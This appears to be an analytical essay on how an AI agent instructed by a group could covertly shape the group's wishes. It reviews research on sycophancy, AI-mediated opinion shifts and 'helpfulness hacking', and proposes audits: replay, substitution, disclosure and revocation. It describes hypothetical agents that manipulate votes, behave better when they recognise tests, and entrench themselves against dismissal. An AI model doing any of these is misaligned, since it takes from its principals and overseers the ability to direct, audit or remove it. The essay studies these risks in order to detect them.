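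A related problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model had begun to flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Users in trials before the release had seemed to like the new version. Because OpenAI made several changes together, the episode isn't a clean test of training on ratings, but it shows that approval can rise while a model gets worse for the people approving of it.

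Experiments with real people give some support to the step from approval to changed attitudes. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the change in attitude along with the flattery, whether or not anyone wanted it. The experiments were short and dealt with individuals, so they don't show whether the effect would last for ten rounds or spread through a group. A similar loop could arise wherever AI systems learn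 from a crowd's ratings, such as when they draft Community Notes, the corrections that X users rate for helpfulness.

### Which wishes should count

The members need a standard for judging an agent that has changed what they want. Each of the four obvious candidates fails in some cases.

If we judge the agent by *the wishes the crowd began with*, the lighting campaign was wrong, since only 40 percent favored lighting at the start. By the same standard, it would be wrong for an agent to persuade members to pay for lamps by telling them about a dangerous step. But people's first opinions can be ignorant or reflect bad circumstances. A member who has never been able to use the paths after dark may have stopped wishing that she could. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take preferences at face value for reasons like this. The members' "first" wishes may also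 depend on which question the agent asked first.

*The wishes it has later* allow people to learn. Kanwal and Tran call their version of this standard *reflective endorsement*. It judges the whole course of events by what a person prefers at the end, so it can identify a purchase that people liked at the time and came to regret. But the agents that pass most easily are the ones that have changed people most thoroughly. After the campaign, 81 of the 90 members are happy with lighting, and a campaign that had won over all 90 would score even better. The result also depends on when members are asked, since they might endorse the lamps in the third round and regret them when the first electricity bill arrives.

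Philosophers and some AI researchers use the term *meta-preferences* for a group's wishes about how its wishes may change. A member may like the new lamps and still object to an agent that campaigns. The association could vote beforehand to let the agent report accidents and prices but not promote a project. This standard respects the members more than the other two, because they decide what sort of influence they will accept.

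But many people have never thought about such rules, and those who have will disagree. If 50 members are happy for the agent to campaign and 40 are not, a majority vote exposes the 40 to campaigning they had refused. The agent can also influence meta-preferences, for example by describing a ban on campaigning as a ban on new ideas. Kanwal and Tran's proposal doesn't solve the problem of who decides, because they themselves chose the five constraints that they call meta-preferences. They acknowledge that the list reflects normative choices and isn't the only correct one.

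*The wishes it would have had without the agent* are the standard closest to the definition of covert control, which asks what the crowd would otherwise have instructed. Kanwal and Tran use this comparison to set a limit on influence. In simplified notation, they require that

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right) \leq B,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ is what the agent does, $\pi_0$ is the baseline for comparison, $d$ measures how far apart the two sets of preferences are, and $B$ is a budget for total influence. They add a cap on the difference at any one time.

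The limit works less well for a group than for one person. Suppose the members set a cap of 8 and a budget of 20, measured by the difference in how many of them favour lighting.

| Month | Favour lighting without the agent | Favour lighting with the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 32 | 36 | 4 |
| November | 35 | 42 | 7 |
| December | 38 | 46 | 8 |

The differences add up to 19, so the agent has stayed within both limits. But it has also reversed the result of the December vote, which lighting would have lost 38 to 52 and now wins 46 to 44. Limiting how much opinion moves therefore doesn't limit how much the decision changes.

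The choice of baseline is also disputable. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it might be minimal intervention in some settings and, in education, what a human tutor would have done. They acknowledge that how people would have been without intervention is a poor standard when that path includes discrimination, addiction or violence. Someone also has to estimate what the figures would have been without the agent, and if the agent does this, it is evaluating itself.

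#### Combining the standards

Since each standard fails in different cases, one response is to require an agent to satisfy several at once. Carroll, Foote and colleagues considered a strict rule of this type, which permits only conduct that is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. It would forbid the lighting campaign, which is worse than doing nothing according to the members' original wishes. But as Kanwal and Tran point out, doing nothing always passes, and in practice the rule might often recommend it. Even useful advice would fail if one possible version of the person would have preferred not to hear it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight standards and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious.

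Kanwal and Tran instead set limits that allow some change. Besides reflective endorsement and bounded influence, they propose that an agent should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. This *epistemic integrity* condition applies to what people end up believing, so it would rule out the scare story about the robbery even though the story was true. A campaign that made members care more about safety without changing their factual beliefs would satisfy the condition.

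They also want an agent to avoid setting people's immediate wants, goals, identities and values against each other, which they call *inner coherence*. If a member values the countryside but also wants bright lamps, the agent could resolve the conflict by finding dimmer lamps or by persuading her to stop caring about the countryside. Their formula measures only how much her wants, goals, identities and values conflict, so by itself it doesn't favour either solution.

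Under their last condition, an agent that is unsure what people want should keep those people's options open. For the association, that might mean renting six lamps for the winter before digging up the garden for cables. This condition is the easiest of the five to apply, because nobody has to know which of the members' wishes are authentic. It also limits the damage if the agent has influenced the members without anyone noticing.

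Kanwal and Tran describe their work as a sketch, and they leave open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use, and how large the budgets should be. They separate what the agent does from how people interact with it, and make designers and institutions responsible for the interaction. An agent that writes its own questions and summaries has taken over much of that responsibility. Their model covers one person at a time, and they expect the problem to be harder with many people who influence each other.

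In the meantime, the association could test the members' later wishes more strictly by telling them how those wishes came about. Before the eleventh round, someone other than the agent could explain that it campaigned for lighting because members it won over would rate it higher, and then ask them again what they want. If nearly all of the 81 still wanted lamps, it would be hard to say that the wish wasn't theirs. If half changed their minds, the agent's 90 percent approval had depended partly on their not knowing why it campaigned.

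## What experiments show about AI influence on groups

In the examples so far, members of the association change their minds whenever the argument requires it. Experiments can show how readily real people do so. Some experiments use people, and others use computer models that stand in for people. The difference matters because the designers of a model control how easily its simulated people change their minds.

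### When agents join the group

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some members of a group are AI agents. Each group had 24 members and played 40 rounds of a description game. In every round, the software paired the members at random and showed both partners the same tangram, an abstract figure made of simple shapes. Each partner wrote one sentence describing it, then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were. People earned more money for higher scores, which gave them a reason to settle on a common description. They knew that any partner might be an AI, but not how many AIs were in the group.

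The researchers varied the share of agents from zero to three quarters. They measured consensus by how similar the members' final sentences were, with higher numbers meaning closer agreement.

| Share of agents | People | Agents | Consensus | Who moved further towards the other side's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 | |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 | Agents, but not significantly |
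| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 | People |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 | People |

With three agents, the group agreed slightly more than people did without agents, and it settled on human-style descriptions with words like "rabbit" and "sit". With 18 agents, it agreed about as strongly, but on words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical". At intermediate numbers of agents, the group failed to converge, though people were already moving towards the agents' wording, even when they outnumbered the agents two to one.

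The paper reports that when agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 60.7 percent of the final words, but this figure is already adjusted for the number of agents. A score of 50 would mean that agents and people contributed equally per head, so the agents were somewhat more influential than their numbers would suggest, rather than nearly twice as influential.

Chen and colleagues think the agents led because they all came from the same model, so their sentences started out similar, and because they then changed those sentences less than people did. The researchers tested part of this by changing the agents' instructions in groups that were one third agents. Agents told to stick to their own wording had more influence on the group's ideas, but consensus fell by a further 9.6 percent. Agents told to copy their partners had less influence on ideas, and consensus stayed about the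 same. When the researchers used a weaker model that couldn't keep its wording consistent, consensus rose to 0.73.

After the game, people in the group with 18 agents agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three. They also thought AI had led the group more, although this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.060). In groups with fewer agents, people were less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it. That reluctance disappeared and even reversed in the group with 18 agents, so people used wording they didn't much like. If the association's agent had counted only the final sentences, it would have reported strong agreement.

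The payments partly explain this. Each person in that group had an 18 in 23 chance of being paired with an agent next, so anyone who wanted the money had a good reason to write like the agents. People in these conditions may have adopted the agents' words without adopting their views.

The larger weakness is that the 127 participants were just enough to fill one group in each of the eight conditions. Members of a group influence each other, so a phrase that happens to become popular early can change the result for everyone, yet most of the significance tests treat individuals as independent. Each condition would have to be repeated with several groups to find out whether consensus really dips at one third. The study also used a single tangram figure, one family of models, and participants from Chinese universities who wrote in English. None of the participants started with a strong opinion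 about the tangram, whereas the association's members might have one about a garden.

### When an AI drafts or speaks for people

The agents in the description game had no special role. An agent that writes the group's position probably has more opportunity to influence the result. The best-known experiment of this kind tested the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents. The system is now mainly of historical interest, since the experiments took place in April and May 2023 and used Chinchilla, an early language model, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026).

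Participants wrote down their opinions on a political question, and an AI mediator drafted a statement for the whole group. They could criticise the draft, and the mediator revised it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the mediator chose its drafts by generating many candidate statements, predicting how each participant would rank them, and using those rankings in a simulated election.

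More than 56 percent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, as *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports, and the statements took account of dissenting voices. But these tests would probably not have detected steering. Suppose 70 of the association's 90 members would accept any of three statements:

- The paths should be safe and pleasant.
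- The paths should be safe and pleasant, starting with better lighting.
- The paths should be safe and pleasant, starting with more planting.

A machine that favoured lamps could choose the second statement every time without losing any approval. Comparing the machine with a human mediator would show only that people liked the statement. Checking for dissent would catch a machine that left out the minority, but it might miss this one, because all three statements could mention the minority's concerns. Even if members' opinions moved closer together afterwards, that would not explain why they converged on lighting rather than planting. A test for steering would need to compare the winning statement with the acceptable ones that lost, or give the same opinions to machines with opposite preferences. The election also needs checking, because a bias in the predicted rankings could change the winner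 even if no member changed her mind.

Later critics have mostly objected to the machine's purpose. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises two of these objections. Volpe (2025) argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, never made consensus the goal. Palomo Hernández (2025) points out that the choice of what to optimise, the training data and the method of aggregation all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Both objections would apply even if the experiment's results were replicated.

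In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had agents take part in the discussion on people's behalf. They recruited 746 Americans to divide a budget among four priorities on questions about AI. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limiting government surveillance and requiring companies to get consent. Each participant tried three processes in random order, and an AI wrote the final budget in all three.

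| Process | What the participant did | Satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued with four AI agents playing invented people | 7.6 |
| Representation | Answered an agent's questions, after which it argued for them with other agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Answered questions from one AI, which then wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

People preferred speaking for themselves to having a representative, and preferred a representative to a single AI. They rated speaking for themselves and having a representative as about equally fair. The study called speaking for oneself "direct discussion", which is slightly misleading because the participant was the only human in the discussion. When Anthis and colleagues asked people to compare an agent with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly, but the participants hadn't tried such a discussion in the study.

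Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions and hadn't said things they wouldn't have said. A few were less happy, and one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". Perceived accuracy didn't explain why people preferred to speak for themselves, since controlling for it left the gap in satisfaction almost unchanged. The accuracy ratings are also participants' own judgments, not an independent comparison of the interviews with the arguments. An agent that had influenced somebody's opinion during the interview and then represented the new opinion faithfully would have received a good rating.

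Participants reported how they would divide the budget before and after each process. Their answers changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points in direct discussion and 13.9 when an agent represented them. These are large changes, but no comparison group answered twice without taking part in either process, so some of the change may be people giving slightly different numbers each time. The averages also don't show whether answers moved towards anything the agents favored. The researchers had told the agents not to manipulate or deceive anyone. Still, 80 percent of participants were moderately or extremely worried that somebody could manipulate such a system to gain undue influence.

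### When a crowd rates the drafts

Community Notes, X's system for attaching corrections to posts, offers evidence from outside the laboratory. Contributors propose notes, other contributors rate them, and X shows the ones that people with different viewpoints find helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes too, with people still doing all the rating. Three of the paper's nine authors worked on Community Notes at X.

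The scoring works differently from a majority vote. It predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n,$$

where $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is how generous this user is, and $f_u \cdot f_n$ is how well the note suits the user's viewpoint. What remains, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness score.

Suppose 80 of 100 raters lean left and 20 lean right. One note gets a 1 from everyone on the left and a 0 from everyone on the right, so its average is 0.8. Another averages 0.7 on both sides. A simple average would rank the first note higher. With $\mu$ and $i_u$ set to zero for simplicity, the formula attributes the disagreement over the first note to viewpoint, so that note scores about 0.5 and the second scores 0.7.

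This makes it harder for one political side to take over, but it doesn't check whether a note is true. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI trained to maximise the score learns to write notes that seem neutral and well supported but are inaccurate. The formula doesn't protect against this if people on the left and the right are equally easy to fool. Li and colleagues didn't test this experimentally, but researchers saw something similar when they trained models on simulated users' ratings.

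Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, later put an AI writer on X for three months, from November 2025 to January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically moderate raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher. The advantage shrank among raters closer to either political extreme, and faster on the right. X showed 13 percent of the AI's notes and 18 percent of the human ones, but the AI's notes tended to arrive later and so collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. Among raters who had seen every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher.

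The data on accuracy are weaker. People who rated a note as less than fully helpful could tag it as incorrect, and they did so about as often for the AI's notes as for the human ones (24.0 and 22.6 percent). The AI also cited sources that a media-rating organisation considers more reliable, although only 58 percent of its links and 38 percent of the human writers' links had such a rating. Neither measure can rule out helpfulness hacking, because raters won't tag a false note as incorrect if they believe it, and a note can misrepresent a good source. The experiment also wasn't a hard test of the warning, because Li and Bakker hadn't trained their AI writer on ratings. In a proper test, experts would check notes from an AI that had been trained on ratings, without knowing who wrote each note.

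X has since moved closer to the situation the warning describes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes an AI "Community Writer" that the community guides partly through the model's training, and reports that AI writers supported 86.0 percent growth in the number of notes shown. That figure counts notes that raters approved of, so it would rise whether the writers became more accurate or just more persuasive. Li and Bakker also cite a report from May 2026 headlined "8 AI bots now write 50% of X's community notes". Raters can reject any of these notes, but the few people who run the bots have a lot of influence over which notes raters get to consider.

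Another feature of Community Notes comes closer to a crowd instructing an agent. Since February 2026, X's model Grok has drafted notes. Contributors rate the drafts and suggest changes, and the system decides whether to revise them. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes and 211,850 pieces of feedback. Suggestions that corrected a fact or added context were the most likely to be included in the next version, while subjective judgements about policy rarely were. Feedback generally made the notes more helpful, especially when it challenged a draft's main claim. But fewer of these notes reached the public than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them.

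Grok therefore responded to suggestions selectively. Ignoring people's policy views may be sensible in a fact-check, and people can still vote the note down, but the agent has discretion over which suggestions count. De and colleagues used a Grok model and X's own prompt to judge whether a note included a suggestion, so the judge may make some of the same mistakes as the writer. They also measured how suggestions changed the notes, but not how reading Grok's draft changed people's suggestions, which is where steering would appear.

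### Simulations

Simulations let researchers vary one thing at a time over thousands of discussions. Anthis and colleagues ran 6,000 in which agents, all using Google's Gemini models, represented invented people and divided a budget. They measured how similar each group's final budget was to the one each invented person wanted. If a person wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chooses 30, 30, 20 and 20, the budgets are 90 percent the same because a tenth of the money is allocated differently.

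On average, the final budget was 75.0 percent similar to what a person wanted if an agent represented them in the group and 68.8 percent similar if none did, a difference of about 6.2 points. Each additional ten words per message added 0.36 points. If that holds across the tested range of 5 to 100 words, agents that wrote the longest messages gained about 3.4 points over those that wrote the shortest, more than half the benefit of having an agent at all. Speaking last in each round instead of first added 1.75 points. In a companion experiment with models from several companies, agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the rest. Whoever sets the word limit, the speaking order or the choice of model can therefore shift the result even if every agent argues honestly for its person. The people represented were invented, so this is evidence about how the agents negotiate, not about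 how humans react to them.

#### A small bias that spreads

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, simulated a social network in which an AI edits people's posts. They first tested nine language models by asking them to improve or draft posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The models tended to shift the opinion anyway. Google's small Gemma 3 made posts more favourable on every topic except atheism, where it made them less favourable. The main analysis included only edits that stayed on the writer's side of the issue, so a writer might well accept them without noticing the change.

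To estimate what happens when such posts spread, they adapted a standard model of how people influence each other:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\, x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\, f(x_j(t)).$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion at time $t$, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The weight $\lambda_i$ is the person's stubbornness, or how much they hold to their initial opinion, and $W_{ij}$ is how much they listen to person $j$. The function $f$ represents the AI's edit, which turns the opinion $j$ holds into the one others read. In the simplest version, $f(x) = mx + (1-m)\nu$, so each edit moves the post part of the way towards a fixed point $\nu$.

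Suppose the association's members write to each other through such an editor, and their average support for lighting is 0.40. The editor moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.80 ($m = 0.9$, $\nu = 0.8$), which adds 0.04 on average in the first round. Members who read the edited posts shift a little, then write new posts that reflect their changed opinions, and the editor shifts those posts too. If members give their original opinions a weight of only 0.1, average support is 0.436 after one round and 0.465 after two, and passes 0.50 in the fourth.

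Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that if everyone is equally stubborn and influence in the network is evenly balanced, the final shift is the one-off bias multiplied by

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)}.$$

| Weight on original opinion | Final shift as a multiple of the one-off bias | Final average support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

All three rows use the same editor, but only the first ends with average support above one half. How much the bias grows depends heavily on how stubborn people are.

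The same is true of the paper's largest figure, a shift of up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. It comes from simulations of opinion on abortion in a real Twitter network of about 80,000 accounts, in which Gemma edited every post by 60 percent of users and none by the rest. The figure is the maximum across many combinations of stubbornness and starting opinion. The one-off bias may also be very small, so 8.9 times that bias isn't necessarily a large change in opinion.

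The simulation also assumes that the same users keep using the editor, that it always shifts posts in the same way, and that readers take each post as the author's real view. Other researchers have tested the basic model of influence on people, but Tsirtsis and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind after reading AI-edited posts. Shortly after they submitted the paper, LinkedIn discontinued its tool for improving posts, which it had offered for more than two years.

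In their last experiment, Tsirtsis and colleagues used X's published instructions to reproduce the feature that asks Grok to explain a post. They tried it on 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. Grok's explanations supported the anti-abortion posts more often than the posts in favour of abortion rights. The researchers traced this difference to one line of the instructions, which asks for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". When they removed the line, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The line doesn't mention abortion, and the experiment doesn't show that X intended this effect. But it does show that a platform can change the direction of an AI's bias with one sentence that few users will read.

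#### Agents with an assigned side

The outcome in the editing study can occur without anyone wanting it, whereas *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a deliberate campaign. The researchers had language models play 200 people, using profiles based on real Reddit users, and discuss a topic for 50 rounds. They then repeated the discussion with 80 more agents, all instructed to argue against the initial majority.

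| Topic | Side the 80 agents argued for | Stand-ins on that side without them | Stand-ins on that side with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The paper's introduction reports effects of 12.5 to 33.2 points, but that range excludes feminism, where the campaign converted almost nobody. On abortion, 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, which appeared only with 40. When the researchers withdrew the 80 agents after ten rounds, opinion mostly reverted, but when they waited until round 30, a shift of 5.5 points remained at the end.

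Another of their tests is more relevant to the association, whose one agent writes to everyone. In a population of 50 stand-ins, a single agent whose posts everyone could see raised the share against abortion from 10.4 to 42.9 percent. So in this simulation, one agent that reached everyone could shift opinion more than dozens that didn't.

These results depend on how easily the stand-ins change their minds, which He and colleagues built into the simulation. Each profile records how much the real user's stance had varied, and the simulation treats users who had varied more as easier to persuade. The stand-ins also change their views without any campaign. Most began against Brexit, but 81 percent of those left to themselves ended up expressing no clear view, which is hard to imagine among real people who argue about Brexit on Reddit. He and colleagues call the results a proof of concept.

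### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies gives a crowd-instructed agent a hidden aim and then measures what the crowd instructs it to do next, but several include part of that experiment. In the study by He and colleagues, the researchers gave agents an aim and measured later opinions, but the crowd consisted of language models and didn't instruct anyone. Anthis and colleagues had real people tell agents what they wanted, and asked them again afterwards, but the agents were told to be honest. Chen and colleagues observed people adopting the wording of agents that were only trying to score points. Plott and Levine showed much earlier that someone can control a committee through its agenda, but the controller was human and didn't need to change what anyone wanted.

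The evidence on people therefore covers some of the steps that covert control would need. People will adopt an AI's wording when they have an incentive to, and they often prefer an AI's drafts to a person's. Their stated wishes can change while an agent is representing them. But the evidence doesn't cover the whole sequence, in which an agent with its own aim changes what people want and then receives the instruction it sought.

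Even a well-designed experiment might miss an effect large enough to matter. The two members who could reverse a close vote in the association are only 2.2 percent of its membership. An experiment comparing people who had dealt with a steering agent to people who had dealt with a neutral one would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift that small, and more if they could talk to each other.

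## How to tell responsiveness from covert control in a given case

The association can't recruit 8,000 people for an experiment. But if the developer gives its members access, they can rerun the AI agent on a decision it has already made with one thing changed, which they could never do with a human treasurer.

Four tests would provide most of the evidence needed to distinguish responsiveness from covert control. *Replay* means giving the agent different votes to see whether its action follows them. *Substitution* means replacing the agent with one that is indifferent between the projects to see whether the members vote differently. *Disclosure* means telling the members how the agent influenced their choice and asking them to choose again. *Revocation* means checking whether the members can change the voting rule, undo a payment or dismiss the agent. Finding out whose aim the steering served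 takes further evidence.

### Replay

Trying every possible vote total catches an agent that always buys lamps, and swapping the names of the projects can catch subtler favouritism. Suppose 46 members vote for lighting and the agent pays for it the same day. An examiner then exchanges "garden" and "lighting" in every ballot, message and quote, so that 46 members now want a garden, at the price originally quoted for the lamps. If the agent replies that the result is too narrow and needs a second vote, it has been holding gardens to a stricter standard. Members who compare its real payments with the real votes might never notice, because each decision looks reasonable on its own.

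The examiner can also swap the members' names on the messages. If the same 90 messages then lead to a different payment, the agent is giving some members more weight than others. She should run each version several times in case the agent is partly random.

Replay leaves out everything the agent did before the votes came in, so an agent can get a perfect score even if it steered the members. It also covers only the circumstances that testers thought to try. Carroll and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems performed perfectly in situations like those they had trained on, then pursued a different goal in unfamiliar ones. An agent that can recognise a test may also behave better during it.

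A record of past events can test a new rule only one step at a time. Pescetelli and colleagues published their data and code, so anyone can apply a new rule to the BeeMe chat and see which command it would have picked at a given moment. But if the actor had then acted differently, the users would have typed different messages, and the rest of the log would no longer apply.

### Substitution

To find out whether the agent's influence decided a vote, the members need to know how they would have voted with somebody else in its place. They could divide the membership at random, sending 45 people the agent's summary about falls and the other 45 a summary by the association's secretary, who doesn't mind which project wins. Suppose 23 people in the agent's half vote for lighting, compared with 15 in the secretary's half. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap that wide roughly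 one time in ten, so the members would have to repeat the comparison over several votes. The gap will also shrink if the two halves talk to each other.

The result also depends on what replaces the agent's summary, but trying several substitutes makes that choice less important. Suppose lighting would get 30 votes after a plain price list, 33 after the secretary's summary and 46 after the agent's. The garden wins with either substitute, so the members needn't settle which is the proper baseline. If lighting got 47 votes after the secretary's summary, they would have to decide whether a summary like hers is normal influence, which an experiment can't settle.

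A substitute agent that is indifferent between the projects may still share the original agent's habits. If both learned to write from the same local newspapers, both will dwell on falls, and their summaries will produce the same votes. The test would then wrongly indicate that the original agent had no influence, so at least one substitute should be something other than a similar language model.

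#### A favourite that wins 27 times out of 30

The order of votes is easier to test, because a random draw clearly favors no project and nobody has to receive a worse summary. In the association's voting cycle, if members vote sincerely, the project the agent holds back until the second vote will win. If the association draws the order by lot, each project has a one-in-three chance of winning. Over 30 rounds with the same cycle, lighting should win about 10 times, with about a 97 percent chance of winning between 5 and 15.

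Now suppose the agent sets the order and lighting wins 27. If it were choosing at random, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would be

$$\sum_{k=27}^{30} \binom{30}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{k}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{30-k} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-10},$$

or about one in six billion. The order is deciding the result, and the agent isn't choosing it by anything like a lottery.

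This shows steering but not intent. The agent may be filling in an old template that nearly always puts lighting last, which would produce the same 27 wins even if the agent never looked at anyone's rankings or cared whether lighting won. The members could move the commission to plants, as before, and see whether the garden starts coming last instead. They could also publish everyone's rankings and start voting with later votes in mind. With the rankings in the example, putting lighting last would then make the garden win, so an agent that follows a template would start losing. An agent that wants lighting to win would do better to pit it against the garden in the first vote. That switch would be good evidence of an aim, though the members still wouldn't know whether the aim came from training, the developer or the lighting bloc.

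The same count would miss an agent that interferes rarely. If it arranges the order in only the three rounds with the largest commissions and leaves the other 27 to chance, lighting will win about 12 of the 30, too few to stand out from chance. Looking only at those three rounds helps a little, but lighting would win all three by chance one time in 27.

If the association votes once a year, observing 30 rounds takes 30 years. An examiner can get the same evidence in an afternoon by giving a copy of the agent 30 invented sets of rankings and asking it to order the votes for each. Nobody has to vote, because the rankings and the order together determine who would win.

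### Disclosure

Before telling the members anything, one can ask whether the developer would be willing to tell them. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein endorse the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, which says that a government should reject any policy it could not, or would not, defend in public. One of their reasons is that a government that breaks this rule risks embarrassment or worse if the truth comes out. The association's developer would probably not want to tell the annual meeting that it holds lighting back until the second vote because it earns a commission on lamps.

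Passing this check doesn't prove much. The idea goes back to Kant, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his version is only a necessary condition for a political principle to be right. A developer may be willing to defend the commission in public, and two blocs may be willing to defend a plan that always ignores the third.

Actually telling the members, and then asking them again, gives better evidence. As with the lighting campaign, many changed votes would suggest that the influence relied on secrecy. But few changed votes would not establish that the influence was harmless or absent. Experiments on *defaults*, options that take effect unless people choose something else, show why.

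Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, in *Warning*, asked Americans to fill in a hypothetical form about their end-of-life care. For five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes, people could accept the treatment to prolong their lives, decline it for the sake of comfort, or leave the decision to someone else. The researchers preselected comfort on half the forms and prolonging life on the other half. They told some participants about the preselection beforehand and others afterwards. Everyone then filled in the form again with nothing preselected.

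| When the researchers asked | Chose comfort, if comfort was the default | Chose comfort, if prolonging life was the default | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before telling people about the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| After telling people, with the default still in place | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| After telling people who had already chosen, with no default | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |

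About two thirds of the original gap remained when people knew about the default and could choose again freely. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the default may have led people to think about the choice in a way that made the default seem more reasonable, but they aren't sure. Similarly, a notice may not undo the effect of a month of thinking about falls.

In the comfort column, people who had comfort as the default gave almost the same answers before and after learning about it, 46.9 and 47.3 percent. The default had made a difference, but this was visible only in comparison with people whom the researchers had pushed the other way. An investigator who saw only the comfort group would have concluded that the default had no effect. So the association should tell members what happened and then compare those who read the falls summary with those who read a different one, rather than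 tell all 90 members about the falls summary and count how many change their minds.

The default didn't affect every answer. When the form asked about people's general goal for their care, at least three quarters of every group chose comfort, whatever the default was. People with firm opinions may be hard to steer with defaults. The participants were also highly educated and knew that the form was hypothetical.

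*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications, covering 15,855 people. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. That advantage is uncertain, because some corrections for publication bias reduced it to about zero, another raised it to 0.40, and the studies that also included people who received no nudge showed no significant difference. But on average, disclosure didn't weaken nudges. Of the 117 results, 103 concerned defaults and only two came from field studies, so this is weak evidence about an agent that writes to people every week.

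People can receive a disclosure without taking it in. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reports that in several experiments, about half the participants or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about what the researchers had disclosed. In one pair of experiments, about a third of participants noticed that the form had a preselected option, and a message pointing it out raised this only to almost 60 percent. A disclosure may fail to weaken a default because many people don't understand the disclosure, or because they had already noticed the default.

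The message can itself be persuasive. Michaelsen quotes one that told participants that accepting the default would help the researchers achieve their aims, which sounds more like a request than a warning. Many of these participants were working on online panels, where researchers decide whether to approve their work, and the stakes were usually low. Disclosure does sometimes reduce an influence. In an experiment on giving away part of a 50-cent bonus, it lowered the share of people who gave from 62 to 50 percent.

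The association should therefore have someone other than the agent write the notice. A notice such as "We ordered the votes so that your paths would be safe sooner" would disclose the agent's influence but also promote lamps. The members should also answer a question or two to show that they understood the notice.

They should then say separately whether they would make the same choice again and whether they object to how the agent influenced it. In an article for the American Marketing Association, researchers report that disclosing the purpose of a default did not change how much it influenced people's choices, but did change how ethical people thought it was. A member may likewise want to keep the lamps but get rid of the agent. Carroll and colleagues think that asking users whether they approve of a change after it has happened is promising, but warn that companies may have a conflict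 of interest when the answers are unwelcome.

### Revocation

The members should test their powers on something small rather than just read the rules. They could cancel an order for a bench, change the voting rule for one minor decision, and give the next round to another agent. Their powers are real if these changes take effect without the current agent's cooperation. They are much weaker if that agent has the only copy of the membership list, the only login to the bank account, and two years of interview notes that nobody else can read.

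The threshold for dismissing the agent also matters. If dismissal takes two thirds of the members, 60 have to vote for it, so 31 can keep the agent in place. An agent that pleases one bloc and one other member is then safe, however it treats everybody else. If the agent counts the votes on its own dismissal, the members don't really have the power to dismiss it.

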